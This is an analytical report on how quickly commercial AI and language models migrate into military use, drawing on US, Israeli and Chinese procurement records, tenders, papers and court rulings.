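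On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk covered by that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

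Anthropic's refusal changed which models the military uses, but it did not keep language models out of classified work. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had much the same result. A vendor's refusal to sell can slow migration only while its rivals also refuse or lack a good substitute. By 2026, Anthropic's competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Israel's use of commercial models

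Israel was already buying commercial cloud services when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Its defence ministry had signed a three-year, $133 million contract with Microsoft in 2021, and the government had a $1.2 billion cloud deal with Google and Amazon. The war increased demand for these services.

Much of what is public about the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI comes from a February 2025 Associated Press investigation, based on internal company information and interviews. In the first two months of the war, the military's use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds. By March 2024, its use of the two companies' AI was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes, about 350 times the storage needed for every book in the Library of Congress.

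An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then search the text and compare it with the results of Israel's own targeting systems. This put commercial AI close to decisions about whom to attack, though it did not choose the targets. In another account from the investigation, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a rocket launcher. The person checking the translation at first missed the mistake, which could have put people on a target list for talking about money.

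The 200-fold increase is good evidence of a sudden change, but not of how much the military relied on language models. The figure depends on how low use was before the war, which the Associated Press did not report. It also combines several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and translation, and doesn't show how much of the growth came from models like GPT-4. The two-thirds rise in server use is far smaller, though it covers an earlier period of the war.

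OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military and pointed to its rules against using its products to harm people. Both statements could be true while the military accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which resold them on its cloud. The Israeli military said its analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine each target independently with senior officers.

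Microsoft at first declined to comment, but in May 2025 it acknowledged supplying Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation, and giving limited emergency help after the attack. An internal and external review had found no evidence that Israel used these services to target or harm people in Gaza. But Microsoft said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, which makes the finding much less reassuring.

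If language models were part of the growth by March 2024, Israel was using them in wartime within about 16 months of ChatGPT's release. The first reported American operation using them came 37 months after the release. The Israeli date comes from a leak and the American one from press reports, so secrecy could explain some of the gap. Israel also had an urgent need, an existing contract, and a cloud account through which it could start using new services, while American units had to wait for accreditation first.

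In March 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was also training its own language model on a large collection of intercepted Arabic communications. Reservists called up from American technology companies after the October 2023 attack brought skills that the unit had lacked. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the unit ever used it in operations.

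In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. The newspaper's sources said the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of that report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

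## Chinese military tenders, papers and patents

Much of what is public about the American and Israeli cases comes from official announcements, leaks and interviews. Far fewer of these come out of the PLA, so researchers rely on tender notices, academic papers and patent applications. These give fairly good dates for what the PLA studied and asked for, but rarely show what it received. No public record gives a confirmed date on which a PLA unit used a commercial language model in an operation.

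### From tender notices to a dataset

The PLA posts many of its smaller purchases online so that companies can bid for them. Two studies from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) turned these notices into data. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined award notices, which name the winner of a contract. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined requests for proposal (RFPs), which invite companies to bid. Both studies cover January 2023 to December 2024 and use much the same method:

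1. The researchers search the notices for a long list of Chinese keywords, from "convolutional neural network" to "unmanned".
2. They sort the matches with further keywords, applied to the project titles.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, compares each notice with a written definition of "AI-related".
4. If the keywords and the model agree, the researchers accept the result. If they disagree, a person reads the notice and decides.
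5. The model extracts details such as the winner and the price. For the RFPs, it also translates the text into English.
6. The researchers check part of the output by hand. For the second study they also read a large share of the RFPs and compared the translations with the Chinese originals.

The main weakness is in the fourth step, because a person may never check a notice that the keywords and the model both misclassify. Such errors are quite likely, since the second keyword list includes everyday words such as "data", "server" and "analysis". The definition is also broad enough to cover data collection and any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI. Some of the purchases in the datasets probably have little to do with AI.

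Translation is also a problem because the Chinese word *mubiao* can mean either a military target or an object, and computer-vision engineers use it in their usual term for object detection. Probasco and colleagues warn that some of the RFPs they list under space targeting may concern only surveillance.

### Who wins the contracts

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. It aims largely at spin-on, the military use of civilian technology, partly by letting more civilian companies compete for military contracts. An earlier policy, introduced by Deng Xiaoping in 1978, encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, a form of spin-off.

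Award notices suggest that many civilian firms now supply AI to the Chinese military. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related notices and 1,560 winning organisations. They looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of the 243 had started after 2010. These 243 firms, which the researchers call nontraditional vendors, won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

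Nontraditional vendors made up three-quarters of the repeat winners but, if each notice records one contract, won a little under half of the group's roughly 1,635 contracts. Where the notices gave a price, these vendors won $100.8 million, or 26% of the repeat winners' total, while state-owned companies won $242.9 million, or 63%. The average contract was worth about $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor and $747,000 for a state-owned company. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

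A firm without declared state ownership isn't necessarily civilian. Sichuan Tengden counts as a nontraditional vendor, but its founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and provincial governments invested in it. It makes the TB-001, a combat drone that the PLA's Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. iFlytek Digital is closer to an example of civilian technology moving into military use. It has close ties to a company that sells speech recognition and translation to civilians, and the PLA hired it to build a speech-processing and translation system. The study sorts suppliers by ownership and doesn't record whether a technology had civilian users first, so it can't show what share of contracts involved migration.

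The universities are better evidence that the PLA reaches beyond its usual suppliers. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank's tracker rates as low risk for defence ties, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which the tracker doesn't list, won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms navigate together.

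McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as the 63% for state-owned companies. They say this challenges the view that state-owned companies face little competition. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least two contracts, and each notice names no more than three bidders, so most firms that tried and failed are missing.

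The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study reports 16%). The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. It is unclear how much of this growth is due to military-civil fusion. China's private technology sector grew enormously during the two decades of the policy, so the PLA would probably be buying more from private firms even without it.

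### What the PLA asks for

The second study draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposals and focuses on intelligence, communications, cyber operations and command. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, translate Ukrainian documents, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One unit wanted a deepfake system that could collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted a language model to search the internet for information about people it might try to influence.

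Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many required delivery within three to six months of signing the contract. The researchers read this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail.

A delivery deadline covers much less than the full migration lag. It excludes the time between a model's civilian release and the RFP, the weeks of bidding, and the months a unit may need to start using the product. Suppliers can also miss the deadline. The deadlines are good evidence that the PLA wants prototypes quickly, but the study doesn't report what share of the RFPs had them. It also doesn't count the RFPs by type of technology, because many are vague or combine several types.

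Some of the 9,000 RFPs therefore involved language models, but nobody has published how many. In April 2026 CSET researchers described a study of the PLA's language-model tenders as forthcoming. It does not appear to have been published by early December.

Many RFPs also require the bidder to have been in business for at least three years, which keeps out young companies. The rule may barely slow the PLA's use of their models, however. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, publishes open-weight models that an older firm can download, install and sell to the PLA as part of a larger system.

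### What the notices leave out

Public notices exclude classified purchases, so both studies almost certainly undercount what the PLA buys. The undercount is probably larger for successful projects. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to later contracts that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. A prototype could therefore disappear from the public record when the PLA starts buying it in quantity.

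Some contacts between the PLA and AI companies may never produce a tender notice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports their finding that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, several times, most recently in August. The committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu were in regular contact, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

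RFPs and award notices do not show that a product arrived or that a unit fielded it. Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how well any of the systems performed.

Other researchers can no longer check the work directly. The RFPs in the second study are no longer online, and CSET omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. If the PLA has become more secretive, a fall in the number of notices after 2024 might wrongly suggest that it is buying less AI.

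### Llama and ChatBIT

The best-known case of an American model in PLA research involves Meta's Llama. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and decision-making. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They built ChatBIT by further training a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

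Meta offered its first Llama model of that size to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked online within about a week. A Llama 2 model of the same size, which almost anyone could download, followed in July 2023. The paper appeared about 16 months after the first release and 11 months after the second. The lag to research use was shorter, because the team must have worked on ChatBIT for some time before publishing.

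Reuters reported on the paper in November 2024. Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its rules against military use. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors.

Meta's first point was correct but had no practical effect, because a company can't take back weights that someone has downloaded, whereas it can close a customer's account, as Microsoft did with an Israeli unit. Its second point is stronger, because the researchers claimed good results without explaining how they had measured them, and did not say whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, added that 100,000 records were very few compared with the data behind most models. That argument is weaker, because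 Llama could already handle language, and a small dataset can be enough to adapt a model to a narrow subject.

### DeepSeek from release to tender

DeepSeek released two open-weight models, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour on support missions. The vehicle was "powered by DeepSeek", according to an October 2025 Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records.

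Norinco can't have designed a vehicle around R1 in under six weeks. It may have used an earlier DeepSeek model, or added a DeepSeek model to a vehicle that could already drive itself. A language model is an odd choice for steering, which needs fast and predictable reactions, so DeepSeek more likely handled planning or spoken commands. The unveiling was a company's product launch and reached none of the four military milestones.

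The earliest dated PLA tender for DeepSeek appears in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence. The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

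There may have been earlier requests for DeepSeek models, since the CSET study of RFPs, whose data end in December 2024, mentions some without dating them. The PLA was also interested in other Chinese models before R1. IANS reports an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models, which were to run on a military office network. Zhipu had been publishing open weights since March 2023 and released a version of GLM-4 in June 2024.

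| Model | Civilian release | Military record | Milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (13 billion parameters) | February or July 2023 | June 2024, ChatBIT paper | Research use | About 16 or 11 months |
| Zhipu's GLM | March 2023 or June 2024 | October 2024, office network | Tender | About 19 or 4 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | February 2025, Norinco vehicle | None | Under 6 weeks |
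| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | March 2025, cyber range | Tender | About 6 to 10 weeks |

The rows measure different things, so the apparent drop in lag from more than a year to about two months is not a like-for-like comparison. The Llama lag runs until a piece of research was finished, but the DeepSeek lag runs only until a request was issued. A unit that was already planning a cyber range could have added DeepSeek's name to the specification in an afternoon. The lags also depend on the starting point. Stanford HAI notes that R1 appeared a little over two years after ChatGPT. The GLM tender came about 23 months after ChatGPT, and the DeepSeek tender about 27 months after.

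The two months also shouldn't be compared with the American lags, which are measured to the date the models became available. Microsoft took 14 months to put GPT-4 on a top-secret network, and Claude reached a secret network in under five months. If the Anhui unit had signed a contract immediately and allowed six months for delivery, it would have received its system in September 2025, about eight months after R1's release, which would still be fast but not exceptional.

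Requests continued after March. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for restricted Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and one of Alibaba's Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures. The DeepSeek model was probably a version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on an American model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick also describe requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

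*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents, from a period of about six months, that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters saw a dozen DeepSeek tenders from 2025 and only one that mentioned Qwen. The two counts overlap because the paper's publisher, the Jamestown Foundation, gave Reuters its findings early. Reuters couldn't verify all of the foundation's tenders.

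Dozens of documents is a small number compared with the 9,000 RFPs in the CSET study, which amount to about 2,250 every six months. If the PLA published AI-related RFPs at the same rate in 2025, 50 that named DeepSeek would be about 2% of the six-month total. Other notices may have asked for a language model without naming one, so the share of language-model projects is probably higher.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts identified by Cheung and Lau, who suggest that state-owned companies are more cautious and slower to follow changes in technology. One large winner was Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region that builds computers around Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work. Like Palantir in the United States, it integrates a model built by another company.

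The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders can't confirm this, because a contractor can install open weights without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

By 2026 the PLA was asking for a wider choice of models. In January it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A request for comments in May named four model families that had to work on a network with no internet connection: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax. If the PLA builds its systems to run several models, it should be able to change models more easily than the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

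IANS also describes a 10 July notice for a DeepSeek cyber range but does not give the year. The quoted requirements, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", match those in the Anhui notice of March 2025. Both notices may belong to one project, since the PLA can announce a planned purchase before it invites bids. Counting each notice as a separate purchase may therefore overstate demand.

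### What papers and patents add

Papers and patents can reveal work that never goes out to tender, and they usually name the institutions involved. Beihang University, which has long worked with China's arms industry, filed a patent application for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack small, slow aircraft. About two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters reviewed concern drones that can recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. But Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, and an inventor can patent a method without building a working system.

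The performance claims deserve even more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That gives the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, barely enough time to read a description of the terrain and forces, and the system less than five milliseconds. A language model can't write a useful assessment that quickly, so the researchers must have run many copies at once or left most of the work to a conventional simulation. Reuters could not verify the claim.

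Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, also used patents and procurement records in *Artificial Eyes* (2025). It described a patent application from December 2024 for training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. It concluded that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models early in 2025. The records support this conclusion if "adopted" means that the PLA had started to buy and test the models, but not if it means routine use.

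A later review suggests that closed models can also contribute to Chinese military research. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It reported that military researchers had collected answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and used them to train Chinese systems. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of a model's abilities without its weights, so a researcher needs only enough access to ask questions. Civilian capabilities can therefore reach military systems without leaving a purchase record, though the resulting system may still be much weaker than the model that supplied the answers.

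### Doubts among Chinese military researchers

DeepSeek has influential supporters in China's defence sector. In May 2025 a senior engineer at the Shenyang aircraft institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that his team was already using it for research. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued that DeepSeek needs about 40% less energy to train than models comparable to GPT-4. They also valued its ability to run on Chinese chips, which would make the PLA less dependent on foreign suppliers.

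Other researchers whom Cheung and Lau cite are less convinced. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought V3 more suitable, but warned that it reasons less well than R1 and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce on a poor network. Some of the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Other concerns were that enemies could study or manipulate an open model, and that commanders would not understand why it recommended a strike.

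Part of this debate seems to rest on a mistake about the models. Cheung and Lau's summary treats V3 as a compact alternative to R1, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. Even after heavy compression, either model would need more than 100 gigabytes of memory, far too much for the computer on a small drone. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions of R1 that could run on one, and some of the papers may refer to those. The smaller versions are considerably less capable, so test results for the full model are weak evidence of what a drone could do.

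Chinese military researchers' doubts are more informative than their praise, because they have little to gain from criticising a model that officials present as a national success. The doubts are also consistent with the tenders, since a military that still worries about unstable advice and small test samples would sensibly buy many cheap prototypes before relying on any of them.

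## American contracts, budgets and defence-industry data

American purchasing records are much more complete than China's tender notices. A public database lists the dates and values of most Pentagon contracts above $250,000, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks the data. The records show that the Pentagon can often sign a small contract within weeks. Turning a working prototype into a product that soldiers have in quantity can take years, and the Pentagon doesn't reliably track how often this succeeds.

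### The buying routes and how long they take

The ordinary route is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from an invitation to bid to a signed contract. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, the median fell from 36 to 29 days for awards below $50 million but rose from 185 to 255 days for larger ones. The 29-day median includes orders under existing contracts, which usually need less work than new contracts. The medians exclude planning before the invitation and anything after the signature.

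An "other transaction" is an agreement that the standard rules don't cover, so officials and a company can negotiate its terms from scratch. This suits software firms that don't want to set up a special accounting system for one customer. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype, it can also buy the finished product from the winner without holding another. Space Force officials said such an agreement cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

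The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon set up near Silicon Valley in 2015, uses these agreements to try out commercial technology. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the process:

1. A military organisation brings DIU a problem, and DIU checks that companies already sell something that might solve it.
2. DIU publishes the problem, and companies have about ten days to reply, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides.
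3. DIU hears pitches from the best candidates and negotiates a prototype agreement.
4. The company adapts its product and tests it with the military.
5. If the prototype works, the military can buy it in quantity.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, though its officials now call that goal an ideal. It missed the goal for 85% of the agreements it signed from 2016 to 2023, and took about 172 days on average. ExecutiveGov gives an average of 142 business days for 2022, or about 200 calendar days, so DIU doesn't seem to have been getting faster.

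| Step | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Contract below $50 million | Invitation to signature, median for 2022 | 29 days |
| Contract of $50 million or more | Invitation to signature, median for 2022 | 255 days |
| DIU prototype agreement | Proposal to award, average for 2016–2023 | About 172 days |
| DIU prototype project | Award to completion, as planned | 12–24 months |
| Authority to Operate | Security approval for a military network | 3–6 months or longer |

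Comparing DIU with the median small contract unfairly makes it look slow, because many small awards are for familiar goods, whereas DIU has to find a company and work out whether its product suits a military problem. The total time from a company's proposal to a finished prototype, about 18 to 30 months, is a more useful figure. The PLA's delivery deadlines are much shorter, at three to six months, but suppliers may miss them.

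A language model would be badly out of date after 18 months. A contract for a service that the vendor keeps updating avoids this problem, but each new model may still need security approval. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, estimates that this approval takes three to six months and concludes that this is incompatible with the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models. Courtney, a Navy officer, cites no dataset for the estimate, but it is consistent with ChatGPT's six-month lag on GenAI.mil.

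Soldiers sometimes use a product before the Pentagon buys it in quantity. In a Defense Innovation Unit project called Harmonious Rook, four companies built prototypes that use commercial data to detect interference with GPS. Officials said that by November 2024 three of them were supporting operations in several organisations. The date of a production contract is therefore a poor guide to first operational use, which may have come earlier, during the trial.

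### How many prototypes reach production

DIU signed 450 prototype agreements from 2016 to 2023, and 62 of them, or 14%, had led to production awards by the end of that period. DIU reports a higher success rate, 51%, because it includes only projects that completed a prototype and counts a project as a success if any of its competing companies won a production award.

The chance that a new prototype will succeed is probably between 14% and 51%. The 14% is too low because many recent prototypes had not had time to finish, and because DIU often pays several companies to attempt a job that only one will eventually get. The 51% is probably too high because struggling projects are also likely to finish late or never. By comparison, nine of the first 23 projects (39%) in the Pentagon's Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which tests new equipment in joint exercises, moved to the armed services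 for further development and production.

DIU's 52 production awards must be a running total through 2022, though ExecutiveGov seems to present them as the result for that year alone. Acquisition Talk's *Highlights from Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 annual report* (2022) gives a running total of 35 for 2021, and Defense Daily reports 17 new awards in 2022 and ten in 2023. The 17 bring the total to 52, and the ten bring it to GAO's figure of 62.

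The fall from 17 to ten came in a year when the value of DIU's prototype awards rose by 145%, to $502.5 million. A prototype started in 2023 would rarely have finished before 2024, so the fall doesn't show that DIU wasted the extra money. But a rise in prototype spending can't be taken as evidence that more technology is reaching soldiers.

A successful prototype can wait years for an order. Two companies completed small underwater drones for the Navy in 2019, and one of them received a production contract in 2023. DIU officials say that the office that wants a prototype may struggle to find long-term funding even when the prototype works well. GAO calls DIU and similar arrangements "largely workarounds" for problems in the main buying system. DIU can speed up the trial but doesn't control the budget for later purchases.

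The Pentagon's total commitments under other transaction agreements also grew, from $1.8 billion in 2016 to nearly $17 billion in 2021 and just over $18 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. These agreements cover missiles, satellites and Covid vaccines as well as software, so the totals don't measure AI spending. From 2021 to 2024, 90% of the money went on prototypes.

That share understates how often the Pentagon moves on to production, because the Pentagon often switches to a standard contract at that point. GAO looked at 18 weapons that began under other transactions and found that the Pentagon had switched ten of them or planned to. But the Pentagon has no reliable record of these switches. For 2023 it reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes begun under other transactions, but only seven were standard production contracts. Officials blamed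 a field missing from the form they had sent out. In March 2025 Hegseth made other transactions the default for the Pentagon's main software-buying programme, so a growing share of AI purchases may follow the route with the weakest records.

### Ceilings, commitments and the growth of AI contracts

Contract values can exaggerate adoption because "value" can mean three different amounts: the ceiling, which is the most the Pentagon can spend under the contract; the obligation, which is the money it has legally committed; and the outlay, which is the money it has paid, often after the company has delivered something.

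Microsoft's headset for the US Army shows how far a contract's ceiling can exceed the money the Army commits. The headset is a commercial augmented-reality device that Microsoft modified to show soldiers maps, sensor images and targets. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement with a ceiling of $21.9 billion. Hardware and software problems delayed the programme, and the Army later reduced its scale and value. By April 2025 the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the original ceiling, and was planning a new competition to replace the headset. GAO gives no figure for outlays, which can't exceed the obligations.

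Some companies receive a larger share of a contract's ceiling sooner. Anduril, a defence start-up, won a DIU production agreement for counter-drone equipment in 2021 with a ceiling of $99.9 million. The government obligated $35 million of that within 90 days.

The choice of measure also changes the apparent growth of military AI. An early Brookings study found that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose about sixteenfold, from $269 million in the year to August 2022 to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The money committed rose about threefold, from $190 million to $557 million.

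Brookings' 2026 count found five times as many Pentagon AI contracts as in 2022. Counting contracts avoids the problem of ceilings but gives a small trial the same weight as a large programme. The increase may also partly reflect labelling, since companies and officials have had more reason to describe software as AI since ChatGPT's release. The contracts that four AI companies signed in the summer of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. That is more than the Pentagon committed to all its AI contracts in the year to August 2023, but it may spend less than the ceiling. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly for drones and other vehicles rather than software. Congress can change a request, so it is weaker evidence than a contract.

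Judging by these figures, the Pentagon is almost certainly buying more AI. The threefold rise in commitments is the best guide to how fast purchases grew after ChatGPT, although it covers only one year and much of the money was probably for older kinds of AI.

### Replicator

Replicator was a rare public test of whether senior officials could speed up buying by setting a deadline. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023. The Pentagon planned to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in battle within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. It planned to spend about $1 billion over two years.

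Normally a military command states a need, other offices approve it, and one of the services chooses a product. These steps can take one to two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman. Replicator's staff worked on these steps simultaneously, often settling questions on a secure call instead of passing memos between offices. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the launch. The first deliveries came within weeks of a public announcement in May 2024.

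Deliveries then fell far short of the goal. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator at DIU, said in August 2025 that it had delivered "hundreds" of drones, with thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). That is fair if drones on contract count, but Replicator missed its deadline for getting drones to troops, which is what Hicks had promised.

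The evidence for "hundreds" is weaker than the number of reports suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the figure to one former official and links to the event at which Allen spoke. Allen had left DIU earlier that summer, so the total may have grown a little by the deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) says that several current and former officials gave a similar account, but the Pentagon would not release a number, which it would have had good reason to do if thousands had arrived.

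Officials and people close to the programme offer several explanations for its difficulties:

- **Late budgets.** Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Replicator's staff had to find money in other accounts.
- **Secrecy.** DIU had no authority to decide what was classified, so another office had to write the rules. They were not ready until spring 2024.
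- **Cybersecurity.** Officials checked and sometimes strengthened a company's defences before naming it publicly. Some start-ups were hard to bring up to standard.
- **Unready products.** Sources told the Wall Street Journal about technical flaws, high costs and bureaucratic hurdles, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags*. Some of them blamed the military for choosing systems that were not ready.

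Late budgets probably slowed production, but they were foreseeable. Hicks and Sherman note that the Pentagon had spent a total of nearly five years since 2011 on temporary funding, yet their plan assumed that Congress would pass its budgets normally. They also have an interest in blaming Congress for the problems. The secrecy and cybersecurity work mainly delayed announcements, so it explains less of the shortfall in deliveries. Unready products would explain more, but the claim that they weren't ready comes from unnamed sources.

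The analyst Bill Greenwalt had predicted this result in October 2023, when he told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such deadlines, except in limited cases outside the normal rules. Replicator showed that senior officials could greatly shorten the time it took to choose a product, but they had less power over factories and funding.

Replicator is an imperfect test of civilian-to-military migration. The first system the Pentagon named, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, was already a military weapon, so adapting a civilian product can't have been the obstacle. The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that the Pentagon had moved the whole programme from DIU to a new group under US Special Operations Command.

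### Faster deliveries in 2026

The Drone Dominance programme has since set even shorter deadlines, for FPV drones. After its first competition, which ended in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered 22,320 drones from eleven companies, with half due within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months later the companies had delivered 13,440, or 60%, and only three had completed their orders, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The Pentagon had still not formally accepted the drones from three of the suppliers.

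Thousands of FPV drones arrived within months, a large improvement on Replicator, though they are much simpler than a Switchblade. The total of 13,440 is still small by Ukraine's standards, since Ukrainian forces would use that many in about a day and a half.

The main cause of the delay was probably a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China. Ukrainian and Russian workshops can buy cheap Chinese parts on the civilian market, but American law bars the Pentagon from using them. That supply chain accounts for much of the speed with which drones moved into military use in Ukraine, and the United States is having to build a replacement. The organisers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make more parts. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the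 Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones after a second competition in August.

Official totals can make progress with drones look greater than it is. The Pentagon announced in November 2026 that one office had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to US Central Command that year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) carries the same press release, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

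### Whether new companies win more than pilots

American officials call a company "nontraditional" if it does not typically do business with the government, a label loose enough to include Microsoft. The Chinese contract studies use the same word for firms without declared state ownership, so the two groups aren't comparable.

Nontraditional companies made up about three-quarters of the more than 30 firms that won Replicator contracts. From 2021 to 2024, about 94% of the money in other transactions went to agreements in which at least one such company played a significant part. But that figure would include, for example, the full value of a Lockheed Martin project in which a start-up supplied one important component.

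The recipients of the money look more familiar. Ten organisations received 57% of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon obligated through other transactions in those four years:

| Type of recipient | Organisations in the top ten | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Managers of industry consortia | 4 | $24.5 billion |
| Traditional defence contractors | 4 | $8.2 billion |
| Nontraditional companies | 2 | $3.2 billion |

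The two nontraditional companies were Microsoft and the drug maker AstraZeneca. No start-up was on the list. Some start-ups will have received money through the consortia, whose managers pass most of it on to their members, but Pentagon records don't always name the final recipient. In four large consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional companies led about 50 to 60% of the projects, though the figures don't show whether they led the expensive ones.

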